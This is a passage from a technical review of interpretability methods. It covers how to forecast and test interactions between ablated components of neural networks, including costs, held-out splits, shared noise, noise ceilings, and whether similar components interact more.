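The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, but measuring every pair of attention heads takes less time than that might suggest. Gong and colleagues' timings, with 48 prompts on one graphics card, imply that ablating all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take about three and a half minutes. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, all 523,776 pairs would take about 26 hours. Direct measurement becomes impractical for larger groups and smaller components. All the triples of heads in the same Llama model would take about a year, and at the same speed, the 61 billion pairs of neurons mentioned earlier would take over 300 years. Extending the exhaustive experiment from ten heads to the full circuit of 26 would increase the running time by a factor of 65,536, from 21 minutes to about two and a half years.

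A measurement also depends on what the experimenter ablates and how. When Gong and colleagues used single ablation to find the backups, the AUC was 0.603 if they replaced outputs with zero and 0.753 if they used the mean. Conditional co-ablation varied less, from 0.941 to 0.974 across four kinds of replacement, but AUC measures only the ranking, so the sizes of the interactions could still vary. When Aghilar and colleagues expanded their analysis from ten heads to 26, the solo gain of inhibition head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017 because they now ablated 25 other heads instead of nine.

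Results may not carry over to other inputs either. Conditional co-ablation worked almost as well on two rewordings of the indirect-object prompt (0.93 and 0.92). But Xu found little agreement between the clusters from synthetic text and those from natural text, even within one model (at most 0.15, where 1 would mean identical clusters).

A predictor that takes little compute could therefore be most useful for choosing which ablations to run. Weights and co-activation can both produce a shortlist of pairs, and ablation can then rule out the false candidates. However, a pair that never makes the shortlist never gets tested. Ablating many components at random and fitting a model to the results is one way to search more widely.

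Another option is to apply the faster predictor to a network that is already damaged. Gong and colleagues computed an ordinary gradient-based score for every head, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers ablated, and ranked the heads by the difference. This ranking reached an AUC of 0.911, and a refined version of the score reached 0.938, almost the same as the full method. The simple version needs two forward and two backward passes over the prompts, while the full method needs 283 forward passes. One ablation therefore gave most of the information that hundreds had, but the researchers had to know which heads to ablate, and earlier work had already identified them in this circuit.

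## What counts as a successful forecast

When researchers fit a model to the results of random ablations, they can test it by ablating new sets of components and comparing the results with its predictions. The template for this kind of test is COAR (component attribution via regression), which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tried mainly on image classifiers. For a single image, it works as follows:

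1. Pick a fixed share of the network's components at random, ablate them all by setting their weights to zero, and record the network's score.
2. Repeat this with tens of thousands of random sets.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score by adding up one number for each component left intact.
4. Ablate new random sets, and correlate the predicted scores with the actual ones.

If $S$ is the ablated set, the fitted model is

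$$\hat{Y}(S) = b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i.$$

The score is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The table gives the three main experiments.

| Network and images | Components | Share ablated | Ablations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 |

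The ResNets are convolutional networks, which apply small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. The third network is a transformer for images.

On ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.65. The best of the four alternatives, which ablates each filter alone and adds up the results, reached 0.34. On ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.74 when the new sets were the same size as those used for fitting, and fell to 0.70 and 0.68 when the new sets contained 12.5% and 15% of the filters. All the sets within each test were the same size, so a model couldn't score well just by learning that larger ablations do more damage. Shah and colleagues also report predictive results for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

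COAR probably does better than single ablations because it measures each filter's average effect while about 1,100 others are missing, as in the test. But its fitted values can be badly wrong about a particular pair. For example, two components may back each other up, so that ablating either alone does no damage and ablating both does damage of 1. Single ablations give each a value of 0. COAR ablates random sets of components, and a set that includes one of the pair also includes the other about 5% of the time, so the regression gives each a value of about 0.05. It then predicts damage of 0.10 for ablating both, a tenth of the true figure. This error hardly affects the correlation, because only about one random set in 400 includes both components.

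A correlation of 0.65 also means that the linear model explains at most 42% of the variance in the scores. Zero-ablating a given set on a given image always gives the same result, so the rest must come from interactions and from error in estimating 22,720 numbers. An additive model can't separate these two sources, since it implies that $I = 0$ for every pair. A test of interaction forecasts therefore has to use $I$ as the target rather than the damage from joint ablations, most of which may be predictable without any interactions.

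### What to hold out

COAR is tested on new sets of components for the same image, but each filter in those sets was already missing from thousands of the sets used for fitting. Researchers can hold out other things, and each choice tests a different claim.

| Held out | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The forecast holds for prompts that nobody used to build it |
| Sets of components | The forecast covers new combinations of familiar components |
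| Pairs | The forecast can fill gaps in a partly measured table of interactions |
| Components | The forecast covers components with no measured interactions |
| Tasks | The forecast carries over to another behaviour |
| Models | The forecast works in a network where nobody has measured any interactions |

Holding out pairs of components is a weaker test than holding out whole components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Suppose a researcher measures all of them and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Each head belongs to 143 pairs, and about 114 of these stay in the training data, so the training data covers both heads in every test pair. The predictor can then score well by learning one number per head, such as how large that head's interactions usually are, without learning anything about which heads interact with which.

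To test the predictor on unfamiliar heads, the researcher has to hold out the heads themselves. Holding out 29 of them, about a fifth, divides the pairs into three groups:

- The 115 remaining heads form $115 \times 114 / 2 = 6{,}555$ pairs, which the researcher uses for training.
- The 29 held-out heads form $29 \times 28 / 2 = 406$ pairs with one another, which are the test.
- Another $115 \times 29 = 3{,}335$ pairs combine a familiar head with an unfamiliar one, and the researcher leaves them out of both.

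This split discards about a third of the measurements, although the mixed pairs could serve as a separate, easier test. The 406 test pairs are also less informative than 406 independent pairs would be, because they contain only 29 heads and a single unusual head appears in 28 of them. Dividing the heads into five groups and holding out each in turn gives 2,002 test pairs, which is still less than a fifth of all pairs.

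Biologists face the same problem when they alter the activity of two genes at once. *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN* (Zhang, 2026) defines the interaction between two such changes with the same formula as the joint effect, replacing damage with changes in gene activity. GrnPFN is a neural network that learns from simulated cells to predict these interactions from the effects of single changes. In two experiments on pairs of genes, 271 of the 273 test pairs included at least one gene that also appeared in the full set of training pairs.

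Zhang then used only 15% of the training pairs, which left some test pairs with two unfamiliar genes, and compared GrnPFN with a regression fitted to the same data. In one experiment, GrnPFN's advantage in cosine similarity was 0.103 for pairs of unfamiliar genes, but only 0.006 for pairs with at least one familiar gene. The two methods would have looked nearly equal if the test had left out pairs of unfamiliar genes.

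### Holding out whole models and tasks

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) held out entire models in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. They trained one predictor on 25 combinations of a model and a task, then applied it to 16 others. For each connection between two components, it predicted whether the connection belongs to the task's circuit. The correct answers are known because the models are semi-synthetic. A compiler turns a short program into a transformer with a known circuit, and researchers then train a second transformer to do the same computation with the same circuit.

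Two models with different names can still be near-copies, so Tan and colleagues treated two cases as related if their programs were identical after renaming, had the same structure, or were proved to behave identically, or if their circuits were equal or had the same shape and the same kinds of component. They kept related cases on the same side of the training/test split. They removed 48 of the 92 candidates as duplicates because their circuits matched those of eight cases they kept. The 25 training cases still fell into only seven unrelated groups, while the 16 test cases were all unrelated to one another.

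The median AUC on the test cases was 0.946, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. The predictor was also tested on larger models than it was trained on, with up to 1,520 connections compared with 262 in training. A second method, fitted separately to each test model without using any known circuits, reached a median of 0.950. Training across models therefore avoided refitting the predictor for each one but didn't improve accuracy.

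The predictor used more than the weights, since its description of each connection included gradients, activations from two versions of a prompt, and the signal produced by multiplying those activations by the connection's weights. It was a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring connections before scoring them. When Tan and colleagues removed this exchange and retuned the rest, the median AUC fell only to 0.926, so most of the accuracy came from the descriptions of individual connections.

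They had expected the exchange to help because the effect of one connection can depend on another. Suppose two connections lead into the same component, and interventions change their signals by $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. For small changes, the interaction between them is approximately

$$\Delta m_1^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_2,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that component's input. No separate score for each connection can capture this product in general. But the AUC doesn't test whether the predictor captures it either, because a connection can belong to a circuit without interacting with any other. The study is a good model of how to separate training cases from test cases, and only indirect evidence about forecasting interactions.

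### Noise shared by the predictor and the target

Researchers estimate damages from a limited number of prompts, so every measured damage contains some error. The interaction is the joint damage minus the two single damages, so if chance makes the measured $D(A)$ too high by 0.1, it makes the measured interaction too low by 0.1. A predictor that uses the same measurement of $D(A)$ contains the same error as the target, with the opposite sign, so it can seem to predict interactions when it is predicting this error.

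The effect can be large. Suppose that every true interaction is zero, that each measured damage has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, and that the true single damages also vary between components with standard deviation $s$. Use $-(D(A) + D(B))$ as the predictor. Its covariance with the measured interaction is $2s^2$, its own variance is $4s^2$, and the variance of the measured interaction is $3s^2$. The expected correlation is therefore

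$$\frac{2s^2}{\sqrt{4s^2 \times 3s^2}} \approx 0.58,$$

although there is nothing to predict.

Zhang demonstrated the problem on data from melanoma cells. The two changes were removing a gene and exposing the cells to interferon-γ, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. Zhang predicted the interaction by assuming that removing the gene has no effect once interferon is present, which makes the predicted interaction minus the effect of removing the gene alone. The median cosine similarity between predicted and measured interactions was 0.899 when the predictor and the target used the same cells, but −0.006 when they used different cells, so the high score had come entirely from shared noise. The corresponding predictor for a neural network would treat every pair as a chain, with $I = -D(A)$.

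To prevent this in the main experiments, Zhang divided the singly treated and untreated cells into thirds. One third was used for the predictor's inputs, one for the training targets, and one for the test targets. Researchers studying networks can do the same with three separate sets of prompts.

Each cell receives only one treatment, so the errors for different treatments are independent. But a network can process the same prompts under every ablation, and the errors then partly cancel when the experimenter subtracts one score from another. The remaining error can raise or lower the correlation, depending on whether the prompts on which A matters most are also those on which the pair interacts most.

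Static features don't have this problem, because the weights don't depend on which prompts the researcher chose. If predictors based on activations or single ablations use the same prompts as the target, they may outperform static features partly because of shared noise.

### How high a perfect forecast could score

Even a perfect forecast of the true interactions will not match noisy measurements exactly. Written in terms of scores instead of damages, the interaction is

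$$I(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(AB) - Y(\emptyset).$$

If each of the four scores has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the variance of the total error is $4s^2$, so its standard deviation is $2s$. Let the true interactions vary across pairs with standard deviation $\sigma$. A perfect forecast leaves only the error unexplained, and so the expected $R^2$, the share of variance that it explains, is about

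$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 4s^2}.$$

If $\sigma = 2s$, this noise ceiling is 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. A forecast with an $R^2$ of 0.4 then explains 80% of the explainable variance. Using four times as many prompts halves $s$ and raises the ceiling to 0.8.

Triple interactions are harder to measure. Each combines eight scores, so its error has a standard deviation of about $2.8s$. If the true triple interactions vary as much as the pair interactions, the ceiling falls from 0.5 for pairs to 0.33 for triples. A forecast may therefore score lower on triples even if it predicts both equally well.

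When an experimenter runs all four ablations on the same prompts, the errors are no longer independent, and the total error may be much smaller than $2s$. A better approach is then to estimate the ceiling directly by dividing the prompts into two halves, measuring every interaction in each half, and calculating the correlation $r$ between the two sets of results. The ceiling on $R^2$ for the full set of prompts is about $2r/(1+r)$. In the example with $\sigma = 2s$, each half has twice the error variance of the full set, so $r$ is 1/3 and the ceiling is again 0.5.

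Reusing data between the halves inflates this estimate because the halves then share noise. Zhang calculated the agreement in two ways. The first divided the singly treated and untreated cells but used the same doubly treated cells in both halves, so it had this problem. The second divided all the cells, which left each half noisier than the full data. The two methods gave 0.685 and 0.567 for one experiment, and 0.157 and 0.123 for another. Zhang therefore didn't treat either as a true ceiling. With a network, researchers can usually avoid both problems by generating more prompts.

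The same check can show whether a dataset contains anything to predict. Before testing GrnPFN on an additional dataset, Zhang required an average agreement above 0.10 between halves of the training data, and the dataset that passed had 0.255. Without this requirement, a poor result might be due to noise in the data rather than a fault in the predictor.

### Baselines and permutation tests

A forecast should also do better than simple predictors that contain no information about how two components are connected. One such baseline is the size of the single effects. Components that do a lot of damage when ablated have more scope to interact, so $|I|$ may be large simply because $D(A)$ and $D(B)$ are. A version that also predicts the sign is

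$$I(A,B) \approx \gamma\,(D(A) + D(B)),$$

with one fitted constant $\gamma$ for all pairs. When $\gamma$ is negative, this says that all joint damages fall short of the sum by the same proportion, as they might if the score has a floor. Zhang used the equivalent for gene activity as a baseline, and GrnPFN did better when no pairs from the target experiment were available. It also did better than a more flexible statistical model trained on the other experiments, but the average margin was only 0.049 in cosine similarity.

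Layer distance is another baseline, because components may interact more weakly when more layers separate them. Depth can also improve predictions in other ways. Gong and colleagues' co-activation score for finding backup heads looked much less accurate once they compared only heads in the last three layers. To show that a new feature is useful, a researcher can fit a model with the single effects and layer distance, then measure how much adding the feature improves the prediction of held-out interactions.

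Working out whether an improvement could be due to chance also requires some care, because pairs that share a component are not independent. One solution is to shuffle the labels of the components:

1. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured interactions.
2. Shuffle the component labels in the predictions, so that all of one head's predictions move together to another head.
3. Recalculate the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times.
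4. Count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling the 10,296 pairs separately would break up the 143 predictions that belong to each head and would usually make the result look too certain. Shuffling labels only within each layer also preserves any effect of layer distance, so the test shows whether the predictor provides information beyond layer distance.

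Zhang's results show that allowing for dependence between pairs can substantially widen a confidence interval. Across all experiments with enough pairs, GrnPFN's average advantage on unfamiliar genes and drugs was 0.091 when it had 15% of the training pairs. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.059 to 0.122 when the calculation treated pairs as independent, and from 0.040 to 0.139 when it allowed for dependence. With 40% of the training pairs, the interval that allowed for dependence included zero.

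Shuffling can also show whether a predictor uses the information it receives. Zhang gave GrnPFN the correct list of training pairs but shuffled their measured interactions. Its cosine similarity on the test pairs fell by 0.226 in one experiment and by 0.067 to 0.157 in the others, so the measured pairs contributed to the predictions.

### A cutoff that failed

Researchers need a cutoff as well as a ranking to decide which interactions are small enough to ignore. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, approached this by calculating the error in an additive account of a network, which assumes that ablating one component leaves the output of every other component unchanged. This assumption is false for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer, because the MLP's input includes the head's output.

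Let $r$ be the stream that the MLP reads, $g(r)$ what the MLP writes, including the effect of normalisation, and $\eta$ the part of the head's output that the ablation removes. If only the head is ablated, the additive account misses a change of

$$\Delta = g(r - \eta) - g(r) \approx -J(r)\,\eta,$$

where $J(r)$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $g$. Khemais proves that the error in this approximation is at most $\Lambda\|\eta\|^2$, where $\Lambda$ is a limit on the curvature of $g$. The missed change is zero when only the MLP is ablated, since the head has already written its output by then.

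A companion paper by Khemais (2026), *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives a formula for $\Lambda$ based on the sizes of the MLP's three weight matrices, the normalisation weights and the size of the stream. A looser version needs only the trained parameters. In 1,200 samples from small trained transformers, the curvature never exceeded the bound. But the bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found, so it is little help in telling serious interactions from negligible ones.

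The companion paper also gives an upper limit on how strongly an attention head can respond to a change at one earlier token position. Khemais checked two versions of this limit at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, and neither was exceeded. The version that uses the actual activations was 12 to 111 times too large, and the version that uses only weights was looser by four to six orders of magnitude. Activations greatly improve the forecast here, but even the better version is far from an accurate estimate.

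Neither bound covers a pair of components in different layers. For these, Khemais imagines ablating both gradually. Let $F(u, v)$ be the score when a share $u$ of the first component and a share $v$ of the second are ablated, each running from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully ablated), and let $F_{uv}$ be its mixed second derivative. The joint-effect interaction is then exactly

$$I = -\iint_{0 \le u,\,v \le 1} F_{uv}(u, v)\; du\, dv.$$

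This identity shows where the interaction comes from, but bounding the interaction would require multiplying the bounds for all the layers in between, each of which is already very loose. In 18 ablations that spanned several layers of the small transformers, the median size was 0.31 logits for the within-layer errors and 0.59 for the cross-layer term. The two often partly cancelled, so the median total was only 0.30 and the within-layer errors were a poor guide to the total.

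The small transformers had learned a recall task. Each prompt lists pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a query. The marker determines whether the model should look up the query directly or decode it first. Khemais ablated 14 sets of components across five of these networks and, for each set, measured the largest gap, in logits, between the additive account's prediction and the ablated network's actual score. The account passed if it predicted at least 90% of the network's answers and predicted the rates of two particular errors to within 10 percentage points. The largest gap was below 6.78 logits for every set on which the account passed and above 9.95 for every set on which it failed.

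Khemais then fixed this empty band as a cutoff and applied it to all 39 possible sets, 25 of them new, using fresh prompts. Nine sets broke the rule, and seven fell inside the previously empty band. Some sets passed with gaps as large as 10.41 logits, and others failed with gaps as small as 4.49. The rule was broken at similar rates by the new sets (six of 25, or 24%) and the original ones (three of 14, or 21%), so holding out prompts alone would have been enough to cast doubt on the cutoff.

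The ranking held up much better, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the size of the gap and the share of answers predicted correctly across all 39 sets, and −0.85 across the 25 new ones. Sets of one component have a gap of almost zero because of how Khemais measured it, but the correlation across the new sets was still −0.81 without them. In a different recall task with a smaller network, the correlation was −0.90 across 15 sets, although Khemais had to relax the criterion for choosing components to get that many.

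These correlations are weaker evidence for forecasting than they appear. The gap and the share of correct predictions both compare the same additive account with the same ablated network, so a larger gap tends to produce more wrong predictions almost by definition. The 39 sets also overlap and come from only five networks, so they are far from 39 independent tests. Finally, the ranking uses the measured gap rather than the bound from the weights, so a researcher must ablate a new set before ranking it, and the ranking doesn't save any ablations.

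## Whether similar components interact more

Similarity is an attractive predictor because researchers can measure it for every pair of components at once without ablations, by comparing the components' weights or their activations in the intact network. The hypothesis is that similar components perform the same function, so ablating both should do noticeably more or less damage than the total from ablating each alone. The size of $I(A,B)$ should therefore rise with the similarity of A and B.

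Two components can be similar in their weights, in how their activations vary across inputs, or in how they affect the output. The composition score and the projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues are meant to detect communication between components, not any of these kinds of similarity.

### The sign depends on later layers

The hypothesis must also include the sign of the interaction. The effect of ablating both components is super-additive if similar components compensate for each other when one is ablated, and sub-additive if their contributions overlap, so that ablating one already removes most of what the other adds.

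Even a pair of exact copies can go either way. Suppose A and B each add 1 to the stream along the same direction, and the later layers turn the total $u$ into a score $f(u)$. Each single ablation does damage of $f(2) - f(1)$, and the joint ablation does damage of $f(2) - f(0)$, so

$$I = 2f(1) - f(0) - f(2).$$

| Later computation | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(2)$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, $u/2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
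| Saturating, $\min(u, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Threshold, $\max(u-1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The copies are the same in all three rows, and only the later computation differs. More generally, if two components in one layer write small vectors $a$ and $b$, then

$$I \approx -\,a^\top H\, b,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream. The similarity of the two outputs is $a^\top b$. The two expressions are proportional only if the score curves equally in every direction, which there is no reason to expect. Perpendicular outputs can therefore interact, and identical ones may not.

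### Clusters of neurons and lesions

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the neurons of image classifiers by their weights and again by their activations, and tested both groupings with lesions (their word for ablations). In convolutional networks they treated each filter's output as one neuron. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a graph with one node per neuron. In the weight version, the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. In the activation version, the edge between any two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images.
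2. Divide the graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for the largest networks, with an algorithm that looks for strong edges within clusters and weak edges between them.
3. Split each cluster by layer.
4. Set all the weights into or out of one group to zero, and measure the drop in accuracy on separate test images.
5. Do the same for 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

They summarised each network with two numbers. The Fisher statistic is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the rank of group $i$ among its random counterparts, written as a fraction, and a low value means unusually heavy damage. If the clusters were no different from random groups, the statistic would be about 0.98. It is sensitive to a few exceptional groups. The effect measure describes the average group instead. It is the mean of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from the real group and $\mu$ the average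 damage from its random counterparts, so 1 means no difference. These are the results when they clustered each network as a whole:

| Network and images | Fisher, weights | Fisher, activations | Effect, weights | Effect, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.123 | 0.883 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.837 | 1.078 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.682 | 0.926 |
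| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.205 | 1.129 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.926 | 0.979 |

Every Fisher statistic is above 0.98, so both kinds of clustering found more groups of high importance than chance would. Hod and colleagues had thought the weight version might do worse because it uses no data, but they found no clear difference. In six of the ten cases, however, the average group did less damage than a random group, and the 0.682 for VGG corresponds to roughly half as much damage. Clustering seems to gather the important neurons into a few groups, so the other groups matter little.

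Neither number measures an interaction. As with Xu's closure test, a group of neurons that each matter separately would pass. This could easily happen in the weight version, because large weights produce strong edges and also tend to make a neuron matter. To test the hypothesis, Hod and colleagues would have needed to calculate

$$D(C) - \sum_{i \in C} D(i)$$

for the real and random groups, which would take only one further lesion per neuron.

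The weight version also compares neurons only indirectly. Two neurons in the same layer have no weight between them, so it groups them only if both connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before and after. This is a kind of similarity, but it ignores the signs of the weights, so two neurons count as alike even if one excites and the other inhibits the same neighboring neuron.

Hod and colleagues found better evidence that the groups share inputs. They searched for an image that excites a whole group as strongly as possible, and in VGG-16 the groups from the weights responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs (effect measures of 1.043 and 1.076). However, lesioning the groups damaged classes more evenly, on average, than lesioning random groups did, in all 20 combinations of network and clustering. If the groups also did separate jobs at the output,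 such as recognising particular classes, the lesions should have hurt some classes much more than others.

The clusters in the weights depend on how the weights are arranged, not just on how large they are. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, compared trained networks with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. It scored each division into clusters by the normalised cut, which is the sum over clusters of the total strength of the edges leaving the cluster divided by the total strength of all its neurons' edges. A low score means the clusters are well separated. Large networks trained on ImageNet were reliably better separated than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but smaller convolutional networks were often no better separated than theirs.

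They also designed a task that a network could split in two. Each input showed two narrowed images side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. MLPs trained on this task were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than MLPs trained on pairs of images from one class. The wiring can therefore reflect separate computations, though the normalised cut doesn't show what happens when a cluster is removed.

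### Similar inputs and similar effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, asked whether units that respond alike also affect the output alike. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. For every pair of units in a layer, they calculated four similarities, each with and without normalisation:

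| Similarity | Direction | What two similar units share |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | activations that vary together across images |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | responses to small changes in the same pixels |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | effects on the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | a large second derivative of the loss in the two activations |

Lange and colleagues then clustered the units by each similarity measure and compared the clusters. The upstream measures largely agreed with one another, and so did the downstream ones, but the two groups agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all the measures to be broadly consistent.

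The last row of the table is particularly relevant, because it is a local version of the joint-effect interaction. If damage is the rise in the loss $L$, and ablation sets two activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ to zero, then for small activations

$$I \approx h_i\, h_j\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\, \partial h_j}.$$

Units that cluster together under this measure are thus roughly those whose effects on the loss depend on one another, and they are mostly not the units that respond to the same images. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether units with similar activations interact more, and its result goes against that hypothesis.

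This evidence isn't decisive. An ablation is a large change, and the approximation holds only for small ones. Lange and colleagues also averaged the second derivative over images before taking its absolute value, so a pair whose interaction changes sign between images can look unrelated. Some of the agreement within the downstream family comes from the formulas, since both measures use the same derivatives of the outputs with respect to the units. Much of the agreement was already present in 500 untrained networks.

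Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, had the largest effect on the clusters. It made units within a cluster near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could supply the information when another was switched off. Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would spread each function over many units and blur the clusters. Because dropout directly rewards backups, similarity has the best chance of predicting super-additive pairs in networks trained with it. Ablating the near-copies singly and together would be a simple test.

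Heads in a language model can have similar effects even when they work differently. For example, Aghilar and colleagues found duplicate-token and induction heads that replace each other.

### Fifteen pairs in a jet classifier

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from particle physics. A collision can produce a jet, a narrow spray of particles, and physicists want to know which jets began with a top quark. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer with four main layers of four heads each for this task. They picked the six heads whose individual ablation hurt performance most, then zero-ablated all 15 pairs. They scored the model by the log probability of "top quark" minus that of an ordinary jet, and measured similarity by the cosine between the heads' average outputs.

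The three most sub-additive pairs, with $I$ of about −1.5, had cosines between 0.90 and 0.95. Rai and Ganguly attribute this to redundancy, in which one head partly compensates for the loss of the other. But compensation would make a pair super-additive.

The figures have a more serious problem. Rai and Ganguly published the sum of the single damages for every pair, which is enough to work out the damage from each head. The table gives the four pairs with both heads in the same layer, listing the less damaging head second.

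| Heads | Cosine | First head alone | Second head alone | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.922 | 1.513 | 0.732 | 0.732 | −1.512 |
| 1.3 and 1.0 | 0.952 | 1.499 | 0.738 | 0.738 | −1.498 |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | 0.901 | 1.499 | 0.638 | 0.638 | −1.498 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.812 | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.638 | −0.738 |

In each row, ablating both heads does exactly as much damage as ablating the second one alone, most likely because the software ablated only one head whenever both were in the same layer. Rai and Ganguly ablate a head by setting a scaling factor to zero, and the second change may have overwritten the first. For the effect to be real, removing head 1.1 would have to undo all the damage from removing head 1.3, and the same coincidence would have to happen in all four pairs, to three decimal places. If only one head was ablated, the values of −1.5 are just the damage from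 the stronger head with its sign reversed, and contain no information about interactions.

In the other 11 pairs, which combine heads from different layers, more similar heads were somewhat less sub-additive, the opposite of what the same-layer pairs suggested. The cosines of these pairs run from 0.03 to 0.48, and the published values give a rank correlation of 0.52 between cosine and $I$, but 11 pairs made from six heads can't establish a trend.

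Communication between heads predicts their interaction better on these 11 pairs. Rai and Ganguly replaced a jet's particles with another jet's, ran the network, restored one early head's original output, and measured how much a later head's output changed. These path effects have a rank correlation of 0.84 with how sub-additive the pairs are. Head 0.1 has the strongest paths to later heads (1.19 to 1.45) and is in the four most sub-additive pairs (−0.31 to −0.44). Negative values are expected when heads act in a chain. The correlation may partly reflect the size of head 0.1's own effect, since disabling it does more damage than disabling any other single head.

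Even if an error-free experiment reproduced the figures for the same-layer pairs, the role of similarity would still be unclear. Every pair within a layer has a cosine above 0.8 and every pair across layers has one below 0.5, so these 15 pairs cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of being in the same layer. There was also no held-out set for checking either explanation.

### Similar layers

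Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, compared similarity with interaction in seven language models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters, using whole layers as the components. Let $g_i(h)$ be everything that layer $i$ adds to a stream $h$. For an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$, they calculate

$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h),$$

which is the change that the earlier layer makes to what the later layer writes. They divide the length of $U_{ij}$ by the length of the later layer's actual output and call the result coordination.

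If the score is the product of a fixed vector $w$ with the stream just after layer $j$, then $I = -w^\top U_{ij}$ exactly. Coordination uses only the length of $U_{ij}$, so it doesn't distinguish super-additive pairs from sub-additive ones, and it includes changes that don't affect the score. But when Kim and Lim subtracted $U_{ij}$ from the stream, predictions worsened more than when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. In Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 6.6 for $U_{ij}$ and 3.0 for the random vector. Subtracting $U_{ij}$ did more damage in every model and for sets of two to six layers. Coordination between pairs also rose during training, from between 0.30 and 0.43 at the earliest checkpoint to between 0.52 and 0.80 at the last.

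Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers' activations arrange the same inputs. CKA and coordination were negatively correlated in all seven models, with rank correlations from −0.66 to −0.19, so more similar layers tended to interact less, at least by these measures.

One reason may be the size of the layers' outputs. A layer that adds little to the stream leaves the activations before and after it similar, and it has little effect on later layers. Kim and Lim point out that their measure adjusts for the size of the later layer's output but not the earlier one's. Depth may also contribute, because the least similar blocks were usually in the early layers, where coordination was often high.

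Researchers often use similarity to choose which layers to delete from a model, assuming that similar layers are redundant. Kim and Lim removed blocks of two, three and four consecutive layers and ranked the blocks by similarity and by coordination. If the measures work, perplexity after removal should be lower for blocks with higher similarity and higher for blocks with higher coordination.

| Models | Similarity and perplexity | Coordination and perplexity |
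|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes | −0.81 to −0.44 | +0.05 to +0.94 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.71 to −0.69 | +0.40 to +0.75 |
| Amber-7B | −0.07 to +0.18 | +0.32 to +0.57 |

Similarity works well in the six Pythia and OLMo models, where it and coordination each gave the better ranking in nine of 18 comparisons. It also takes far less computation because it needs no altered runs. But it fails in Amber, where removing the block ranked safest by similarity did more damage than removing the one ranked riskiest, for all three block lengths. With two layers removed, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 55.7 for the block ranked safest and to 26.9 for the one ranked riskiest. A researcher could not have foreseen this from the similarity scores, since CKA and coordination were as closely related in Amber (−0.48) as in OLMo.

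Removal cost is also a different target from interaction, because it includes each layer's separate effect.

### Dependence is not interaction

Activation similarity is a statistical dependence between two components, which can exist without any interaction. Suppose two components have activations $a$ and $b$ that are always equal, and the score is $a + b$. They are perfectly correlated, but the damage from ablating both is the sum of the damages from ablating each, so $I = 0$. Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the score is $ab$. They are uncorrelated, but on every input where both are 1, ablating either or both removes the whole score, so $I = -1$.

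Two components often correlate because they share an input, as all the heads in a layer do when they read the same residual stream. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well heads predict each other by fitting linear maps from one head's vectors to another's, on about 30,000 tokens of web text. In Llama-3.1 8B, a single other head explained a median of 57% of the variance in a head's keys, and the five best predictors together explained 76% on average.

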